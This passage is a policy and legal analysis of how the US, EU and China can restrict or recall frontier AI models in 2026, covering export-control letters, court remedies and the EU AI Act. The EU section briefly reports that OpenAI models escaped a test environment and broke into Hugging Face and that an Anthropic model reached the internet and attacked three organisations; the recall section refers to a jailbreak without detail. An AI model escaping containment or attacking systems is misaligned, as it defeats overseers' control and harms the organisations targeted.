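The Act would make a future order against a hosted model easier to defend, but how much easier depends on which version becomes law. Freshfields describes remote access under the bill as a foreign person using a network to access a controlled item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. If BIS treated a model as a controlled item, this definition could cover a French user in Paris and perhaps one in Chicago, since neither is in the data centre. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items and users the new controls covered.

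The Senate bill, S. 3519, is narrower. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure services too limited and recommends expanding it. A definition written for companies that rent out processors might not cover a company that sells answers from its own model.

The Senate had not yet voted on its version by 30 July, when Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. If the bill does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

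### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It had built its software, which helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have hurt it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

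According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow. It also argued that the directive violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, and that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. In its complaint, Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case.

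Anthropic, the company with the most direct interest in the answer, did not join the case. It referred reporters who asked about the lawsuit to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it to resolve the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department at the time, and a lawsuit could have made those talks harder. It was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

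Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access to its models. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, announces the dismissal but mentions no ruling on the order. One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, and not only about Legion. The dismissal left that question unresolved, along with whether access is an export.

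### Who decided inside the government

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the three letters that imposed, partly relaxed and then removed the controls. White House advisers and the Treasury secretary had pressed Anthropic to take the models down on 12 June, but the legal power they were threatening to use belonged to the Commerce Department. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had determined that the safeguards were good enough for certain partners to use Mythos 5, Axios reported.

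In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. According to S&P Global, he said an is-informed letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Imposing a licence requirement can therefore involve fewer departments than granting a licence normally does.

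Kessler's answer fits one of Lutnick's legal bases better than the other. BIS can act on its own to inform a company about a military-intelligence risk. But the emerging-technology power depends on an earlier interagency process to identify the technology, even if the letter itself needs no further approval. Kessler may have meant only that the letter needed no further approval, in which case he did not answer the House members' question about the earlier process.

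Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself. Kessler replied that CAISI, another part of Commerce, does this kind of assessment. He did not describe any assessment CAISI had made of Amazon's jailbreak before the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later found even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong", so officials either acted before they had this judgement or were worried about something else, such as who could get access to Mythos 5.

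Responsibility for frontier models is also split, which could cause trouble later. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered, and Commerce is only consulted. But if a developer ignores the voluntary framework, Commerce holds the power that Kessler pointed to. The NSA could conclude that a model is too dangerous to release widely and still need Commerce Secretary Lutnick to act. He could also act against a model that the NSA had never classified.

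The main routes for limiting a model put the decision in different hands:

| Route | Example from 2026 | Who decided | Legal power used | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices asked and OpenAI agreed | None | OpenAI formally, though it waited for the administration |
| Limited preview, chosen by the company | Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | None | Anthropic |
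| Limited preview, approved by the government | Mythos 5, 26 June | The commerce secretary | Export control | The commerce secretary |
| Recall | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | The commerce secretary | Export control | The commerce secretary |
| Company choice | Anthropic's release pause, November | Anthropic | None | Anthropic |

### The same power before launch

Export law gives officials the same power before a launch as after it. BIS can send an is-informed letter about any item that the regulations cover, whether or not the public has it. The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 but ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 after its launch. Lutnick could have sent such a letter to Anthropic on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 launched, or to OpenAI on 25 June.

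A letter on 8 June would probably have worked as a hold, because Anthropic had no way to check nationality and so could not have launched Fable 5 to Americans alone.

In some ways, the government's legal position would have been stronger before the launch. Anthropic could not have argued that the software was already published, and no customer in Legion's position would have lost a tool it was paying for. But the main weakness would have remained, because it is not obvious that a reply to a foreign user is an export, whether the reply is planned or has already been sent. The NSA reportedly pushed for emergency controls before the launch, which suggests that some officials considered acting then.

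The White House may have asked OpenAI rather than ordered it because officials expected the company to agree, since it had already promised to cooperate with government reviews. A request also let the government avoid publicly relying on a doubtful legal theory again, only weeks after Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. And because the Fable 5 order was still in force, the government could benefit from its power without using it a second time.

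Export control restricts only foreigners' access. In June it led to a complete recall because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from everyone else. A developer that had verified its users' citizenship or residence status could obey the same letter and keep selling the model to Americans, including criminals. If developers build such checks to protect themselves against another order, export control will become a less effective way of taking a model offline, and the government would need a different law to stop domestic use.

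### Proposals for an explicit power

Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about whether BIS has authority over remote access, but it would not create that framework. It would still be an export law, and it sets no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

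Anthropic supports giving the government more explicit authority. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. He wanted third-party assessments to inform the decision, and protection against political favouritism. After the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute, but objected to how the government had stopped its model.

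Commerce could also publish more of its controls under its existing powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a holding category called 0Y521 once it has worked out which technical features of a model concern it. Every developer could then see the threshold, including those that had never received a letter. The control would treat models with the same capabilities alike, but it would not resolve the dispute over remote access.

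In his July testimony, Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier model releases, but he showed little enthusiasm for rulemaking in general. When Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. An is-informed letter is faster to issue than a new rule and easier to aim at one developer, so BIS has little incentive to replace these letters with rules unless Congress or a court requires it.

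## Notice, reasons and appeal

In June 2026, the US government limited models from Anthropic and OpenAI without holding a formal hearing for either company or setting a deadline for lifting the limits. Anthropic could in principle have challenged the order it received. OpenAI had more time to talk because it received a request instead, but that left it with no decision to challenge.

The table compares the notice, reasons and chance to appeal that each company got. It leaves out previews and pauses that companies chose themselves, because a company has no reason to appeal against its own decision.

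| | Requested hold (GPT-5.6) | Preview approved by the government (Mythos 5, 26 June) | Recall (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Talks before the launch | Not needed, because access widened | 90 minutes according to Anthropic, several hours according to officials |
| Written reasons | None published | A brief reference to progress and safeguards | Two legal provisions and a general risk |
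| Access to the evidence | OpenAI had its own test results | None published | A verbal account from officials, plus a report Anthropic had already seen |
| Chance to reply | Negotiation | Negotiation | Calls before the letter, meetings after it |
| Deadline for a final decision | None | None | None |
| Appeal | None | To BIS, in principle | To BIS, or to a court on narrow grounds |

### The 90 minutes

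Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the government's directive. But an Anthropic source told Axios that officials set that deadline before the directive, in a call at 1 pm on 12 June, and that it was for taking the models down voluntarily. The directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm and allowed no further time.

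Officials say they had spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to act. If so, the company had most of a working day between the first request and a binding order. The White House says it had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a partner's access to Mythos, but a source close to Anthropic disputes this. Either way, the disagreement over access gave Anthropic no warning about the jailbreak.

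Ninety minutes is enough time to switch off a model but not to investigate and repair a reported fault. A source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said Anthropic immediately asked what the threat was so it could fix it.

### Reasons and evidence

In his letter, Lutnick cited his legal powers and a general risk that foreign military intelligence could use the models. He imposed the restrictions "until further notice" and did not explain why they were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. Anthropic's lawyers could use the citations to prepare a case, but its engineers could not tell from them what to repair.

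Officials described the jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally, though the company had already seen what it believed was the report behind the order. If Amazon had told only the government, Anthropic would have had to answer a claim it could not examine.

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for much of the missing information. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked when officials first raised their concern, which technical evaluations the officials had relied on, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria Lutnick would use to restore access and who would decide, and requested answers by 26 June.

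On that date Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected organisations. He gave slightly more explanation this time. Axios reported that, besides mentioning progress with Anthropic, he wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that he considered the safeguards appropriate.

### Remedies within the Commerce Department

Anthropic could have applied for a licence. The ordinary rules, set out in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), give applicants much more than Anthropic received on 12 June. BIS must normally resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. If it intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant in writing the legal basis and, where national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. It must also identify any changes that would make it reconsider and name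 an official who can discuss the case. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

These protections would have come slowly. If Anthropic had applied on Monday 15 June, BIS could have taken until 13 September to decide, or longer, since time spent on some inquiries doesn't count towards the deadline. Officials would also have started from a presumption of denial, and under the military-intelligence rule Anthropic would have had to include everything it knew about the military users in question, which would have been hard to do because nobody had told it who they were.

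The other internal remedy is an appeal under Part 756 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Appeals and Judicial Review* allows anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action to appeal within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The deadline for the June letter was 27 July. The rules do not exclude is-informed letters like the one Anthropic received, though they do exclude several other kinds of decision, such as new regulations and decisions on removing a company from the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties.

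The appeal goes to the under secretary who heads BIS, currently Jeffrey Kessler. He may delegate it to another BIS official, and he decides whether to grant an informal hearing. He must give written reasons for his decision but only has to reach it "within a reasonable time". The original order stays in force unless he agrees to suspend it.

Kessler would have been in an awkward position judging the June order, because his superior, Lutnick, had signed it and Kessler himself defended it to Congress in July. The government might also have argued that a letter from the commerce secretary was not an action by BIS, though S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House committee that "we" issue such letters.

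Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, 18 days after the order. Neither formal remedy guaranteed an answer that quickly.

### What a court could review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. It requires agencies to give notice of most new rules and consider public comments, sets out how formal hearings work, and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack enough evidence.

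The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The two exceptions both concern civil penalties. A company can therefore get a formal hearing if BIS wants to fine it for disobeying an order, but not if it obeys the order.

A company can still bring an *ultra vires* claim, which argues that officials exceeded their powers. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. The Commerce Department had put a textile company in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labour. The company argued that the statutory provision for the list covered threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but not human rights abuses.

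The court refused to block the listing and compared the lawsuit to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt with little chance of success. It held that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in interpreting the law is not enough. The judges gave the executive extra deference on national security and declined to examine whether the department's facts or explanation were adequate. They also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support such a claim.

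Some of the best-known objections to the June order look weaker under this test. A court might agree that answering a foreign user's prompt is not an export and still treat the government's contrary view as an ordinary legal error. Critics of the order also argue from a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act. The textile company made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court rejected it.

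Claims based on an explicit command in the statute would have a better chance. Section 4817, Lutnick's first legal basis, contains two such commands. It requires notice and comment, and the APA exemption does not remove that requirement because Congress wrote it into the ECRA itself. It also bans controls on informational materials. But a company that won on either point would still face Lutnick's second basis, the military-intelligence regulation, which a court might be reluctant to review closely.

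Constitutional claims are also still available, because Section 4821 does not mention them and courts generally expect Congress to be explicit if it wants to bar them. Anthropic could have argued that the government had stopped it from selling a product without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard. Courts often let officials act first in a real emergency if a hearing follows promptly, so this claim would have grown stronger the longer the order lasted. Anthropic could also have made a free-speech claim over the restriction on the model's answers, though courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects such answers.

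In either kind of case, the government may show the judge classified evidence without the company or its lawyers present. *Out of Control*, a law journal article on another part of American export control, calls court challenges "relative long shots" because national security carries so much weight.

These complaints are older than the dispute over AI. Moloney (2025) criticised Entity List decisions for poor transparency, long delays and limited judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on procedure, had examined an earlier version of the exemption in its Recommendation 91-2. It concluded that the exemption was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it, but Congress included an exemption again in the 2018 Act.

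### A request leaves no decision to appeal

OpenAI could discuss the terms of its hold before it launched GPT-5.6, and it kept the legal right to refuse. It would have had difficulty challenging the government's request in court. The APA lets courts review agency action, which the law defines as a rule, order, licence, sanction or equivalent, or a failure to act. A request that a company may decline does not easily fit this definition. The export-control exemption would not have applied, because the White House offices that made the request were not using the ECRA.

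The June executive order did not help developers either, because Section 5(c) provides that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause, but it matters here because the order is the main public description of how the voluntary process should work. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, or rejected a trusted partner without explanation, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would need a separate right, perhaps under an agreement protecting its intellectual property.

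A company could argue that a threat turned the request into an order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Courts have sometimes treated official threats as coercion, especially in free-speech cases, but the company would have to prove the threat. The argument would have been harder for OpenAI to make because it had publicly described the staged release as the best route to a wide launch.

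Even so, a company may sensibly prefer a request. OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations straight away and did not risk prosecution if a foreign employee used it. It also avoided a formal finding that its model threatened national security, which might have frightened customers and investors. The preview lasted 12 days before the reported green light, far fewer than the 90 days BIS can spend on a licence application.

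OpenAI had no assurance that the hold would last only 12 days. Because there was no formal decision or deadline, officials could have extended it to 12 weeks by postponing their answer. They also published no reasons for the hold or the clearance, so the next company to receive a request can learn little from OpenAI's experience.

### Customers and rejected partners

Anthropic's customers had even less warning than Anthropic did. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that they had no transition period, so a company using Fable 5 could not finish its work or test a replacement before it lost access to the model.

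In theory, a customer could appeal to BIS, as anyone directly affected can. But the 45 days to appeal run from the date on a notice that BIS sends privately to the developer. Customers learned of the recall from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after he sent it. If the letter had not leaked, a customer would have struggled to explain precisely what was wrong with it.

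A customer needs standing to sue, meaning that the government's action caused it a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Legion LegalTech had a reasonable claim to standing because it paid for the model and employed Canadians whom the order directly affected. A customer with only American staff would have had a harder case, since the government could reply that its order let them keep using Fable 5 and that Anthropic had chosen to block all users. The customer could answer that officials knew Anthropic had no practical alternative.

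During a hold, most would-be customers lose only the chance to use an unreleased product. They may not know that the government caused the delay.

Organisations left out of a preview are in a similar position. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex to his letter. An organisation missing from the annex may not have received a refusal, so it may have had no stated reasons to dispute. With GPT-5.6, an excluded customer could not tell whether OpenAI had passed it over or the government had objected. When a company alone chooses the partners, there is usually no government decision to appeal, and businesses can generally choose their customers.

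The US government wants much better protection for itself as a customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum issued a week before the recall. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and the June order cut them off without their knowledge and approval.

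### Speed, secrecy and review afterwards

A government may have good reason to act against a dangerous model without much notice. Once a jailbreak becomes known, attackers could use it within hours, and announcing a shutdown in advance would encourage them to hurry. Giving detailed reasons could spread the technique to more people or reveal how an intelligence agency learned of the threat. The government can also reverse a mistaken shutdown of a hosted model, but not a successful attack on a hospital or a bank.

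This justifies acting before a hearing more than it justifies giving no reasons or allowing no review. On 12 June, officials sent the letter more than four hours after setting the 90-minute deadline, and users kept access until about 10 pm. Officials had time to write a page describing the fault and what Anthropic had to do about it. They could have sent it confidentially, since Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak and had a strong interest in keeping it from attackers.

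BIS already has a procedure for urgent cases, set out in eCFR's *Temporary denials*. The bureau can obtain an order suspending a person's export privileges without first hearing from them, if it shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order must describe the violation and explain why there was no hearing, in terms that protect national security. It lasts at most 180 days unless an official renews it, and BIS must publish it.

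The person subject to the order can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has 10 working days to recommend a decision. The under secretary then has five working days to make the final decision. The order stays in force during the appeal.

BIS could not simply have used this procedure on Fable 5, because Anthropic was not about to break any export rule when it launched the model. But a similar timetable would have been workable. If Anthropic had appealed on 15 June, the judge's recommendation would have been due on 30 June and the final decision by 8 July. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, so the appeal would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. But it would have let someone outside BIS examine the evidence, and it would have limited the wait if the negotiations had failed.

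The deadlines are not always reliable. In a case published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the judges' office received an appeal against a temporary denial order on 12 February. The judge issued a recommendation about three months later, on 14 May, and by then considered the appeal moot. A frontier developer could lose much of a model's commercial life in that time, so a deadline would need a consequence, such as the order expiring if officials missed it.

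A proposal in War on the Rocks would have Congress create a new emergency power over frontier models. Officials would have to justify each order in writing, keep it proportionate and observe strict time limits, and courts could review it. A separate body would evaluate models, and the government would bear the burden of proof. This would correct the main weakness of the BIS appeal, in which the bureau reviews its own side's decision. Congress would have to ensure that the evaluators could work quickly, or officials would have a reason to return to export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to them.

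On the night of the recall, Anthropic asked for something similar, a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in criticising the order, but the process it asked for would also let officials block its own future models.

Poor procedure may also leave officials less informed. Nolan reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A company that fears a shutdown within hours has a reason to consult its lawyers before reporting a weakness, even if a quick report would help everyone.

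Representative Gregory Meeks objects that private letters are replacing rules that apply equally to everyone, so better letters to individual companies would not satisfy him. OpenAI and Google would not have learned which capabilities would lead to the same order even if BIS had explained its order to Anthropic in full. Congress also may not be told about these letters. Section 4821 requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, and to explain why, but an is-informed letter does not amend them. BIS can therefore take a model away from millions of users without notifying Congress, although a minor change to its rules would require notice.

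## How the EU, China and other governments stop a model

A European Union law gives the European Commission the power to recall an AI model. The United States had no such law in June 2026. The Commission has held this power since August but has so far only asked companies for information. China acts mainly before launch, requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Without laws on AI models, Italy used its personal data rules to suspend ChatGPT, and Indonesia and Malaysia used their online content rules to suspend Grok.

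### Evaluating a model in the EU

The AI Act gives the Commission increasingly strong powers over general-purpose models in Articles 91 to 93. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office, a part of the Commission, examine the model itself, and Article 93 lets the Commission request changes or a recall.

Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office must consult a board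 of member states' representatives before starting an evaluation.

A panel of up to 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel and must include the relevant facts and a justification. The AI Office can act on a warning from scientists with no commercial stake in the model, whereas the warning about Fable 5 came from one of Anthropic's investors.

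The Act allows the Commission to request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

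A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The company can object to an outside expert it considers unqualified or too close to a competitor, but it cannot choose its own evaluator.

### Requesting a restriction or recall

Article 93 lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation
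- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

Only the second of these depends on an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall without first examining the model, although it would have to explain why such a severe step was necessary. EU courts also expect officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works, so a recall would be hard to defend if a new filter could have solved the problem.

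The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The Fable 5 dispute ended in a similar way, but in the EU the Commission would adopt the commitments in a formal decision. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly.

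An EU recall would also be easier to limit than the American order was. The Act concerns the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking users in the 27 member states, as companies already do with other services, without checking anyone's nationality. Customers elsewhere could keep the model. Some people in Europe would get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

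### The company's right to be heard

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law written for inspecting ordinary products such as toys and electrical goods. Under Article 18, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them, and give it at least 10 working days to respond before the measure takes effect.

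If these rules had already applied on Friday 12 June 2026, and the Commission had told Anthropic that day that it intended to recall Fable 5, Anthropic would have had until at least 26 June to reply. That is far longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic says American officials gave it, but it is also a long time to leave a model online if attackers are already using it.

If a measure is too urgent for a prior hearing, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. Article 5(3) of the 2026 procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

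This power is the EU's closest equivalent to the American order, and because it can keep a model off the market, it could also work as a hold. But the Commission needs evidence that the company appears to have broken the Act, so a developer that had met all its duties could argue that the power did not apply, however dangerous its model turned out to be. Interim measures do not appear in Articles 92 or 93 of the Act. The Commission created them in a regulation, citing its powers to set the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings over fines. A company facing an emergency ban could therefore argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislators had not granted. The regulation sets no maximum length for interim measures.

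### Fines for refusing

The Commission cannot switch off a hosted model itself, so it relies on fines to make a company comply. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 is itself a ground for a fine, as is refusing access for an evaluation.

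Companies get more protection against a fine than against an urgent ban. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the evidence without redactions if they agree not to share it with the company. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

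That court review covers only fines. To challenge the recall itself, a company would normally have to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and separately ask the court to suspend it during the case. Unlike the American law behind the Fable 5 order, the AI Act contains no provision meant to exclude such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

### What the Commission has done so far

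These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them on Fable 5 in June. They also do not yet apply fully to every model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the official text of 27 July shows no changes to Articles 92, 93 or 101. The main delays are to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

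The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, notes that the requests were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

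By then the Commission had two serious incidents to consider. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported that one of its models reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

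In October the AI Office approached OpenAI and Anthropic directly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

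The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In response, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93, so nobody knows how quickly it could carry out a recall or what evidence it would require.

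The investigation may also show how much power the Commission has before a launch. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a model that Europeans are using but has little power over the same model before launch, when it might already be able to break out of a laboratory. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which may be too optimistic.

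In practice, European officials have also relied on companies' cooperation. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, Stan reports. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups call on the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, up to removing models from the market.

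### China's assessment before launch

China regulates public chatbots mainly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only develops in its laboratory or uses internally.

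Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, that phrase covers almost any chatbot the public can use to discuss the news. The filing records who runs the service, how it works and how the company controls it.

The final text does not explicitly require companies to finish the process before they launch. An earlier draft did, and the separate rules on algorithm filing let companies file up to 10 working days after a service starts. But the CAC treats clearance as a condition for opening a generative service to the public. Baidu gave invited users and business customers something close to a limited preview of its chatbot Ernie Bot from March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval.

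A company normally applies through the CAC's office in its province, which checks the application and tests the service before passing it to the national regulator. The process often takes several months. A business that builds an app on a model that has already passed can usually complete a lighter registration instead. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full process, according to the CAC.

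The most detailed public account of the tests is TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document by the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others cover discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

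| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

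The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, and the model has to discuss them acceptably. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document on 1 November 2025.

The Chinese tests mainly concern a model's answers to the public, whereas the NSA's threshold in the American review of frontier models concerns how well a model can attack computer systems. A model that was excellent at finding flaws in web browsers could pass the Chinese tests if it answered the questions well. A small model with almost no dangerous capabilities still needs clearance if the public can chat with it.

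Under this system, companies know the pass marks in advance and can test themselves against them, which OpenAI could not do when it held back GPT-5.6. The timing is less certain, and meeting the published marks does not guarantee approval, because officials also run their own tests.

### Suspending a service in China

Officials can still suspend a service after it passes the assessment. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can punish breaches of the Measures under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not cover the case, Article 21 lets officials issue a warning and order the company to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

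Local offices have used suspensions against small services. In 2024, officials in a district of Chongqing made an AI writing website switch off its text generation for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. The CAC also runs national campaigns, and in the first stage of one in 2025 it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including tools for making fake nude images and apps that had not completed the required procedures. It has not had to recall a leading Chinese model in this way, perhaps partly because developers have strong reasons to settle problems with officials before launch.

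Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. The Interim Measures are much less useful against open-weight models, because officials can stop only the websites that run them.

China's main legal change in 2026 was an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January. It refers to AI directly for the first time, with commitments to support research and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also raises the highest fines to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. It does not replace the filing system or create a separate procedure for recalling a model. In December 2025 the CAC also published draft rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality. The draft would require a further security assessment when a service reached one million registered users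 or 100,000 monthly users, adding a check after launch to the one before it.

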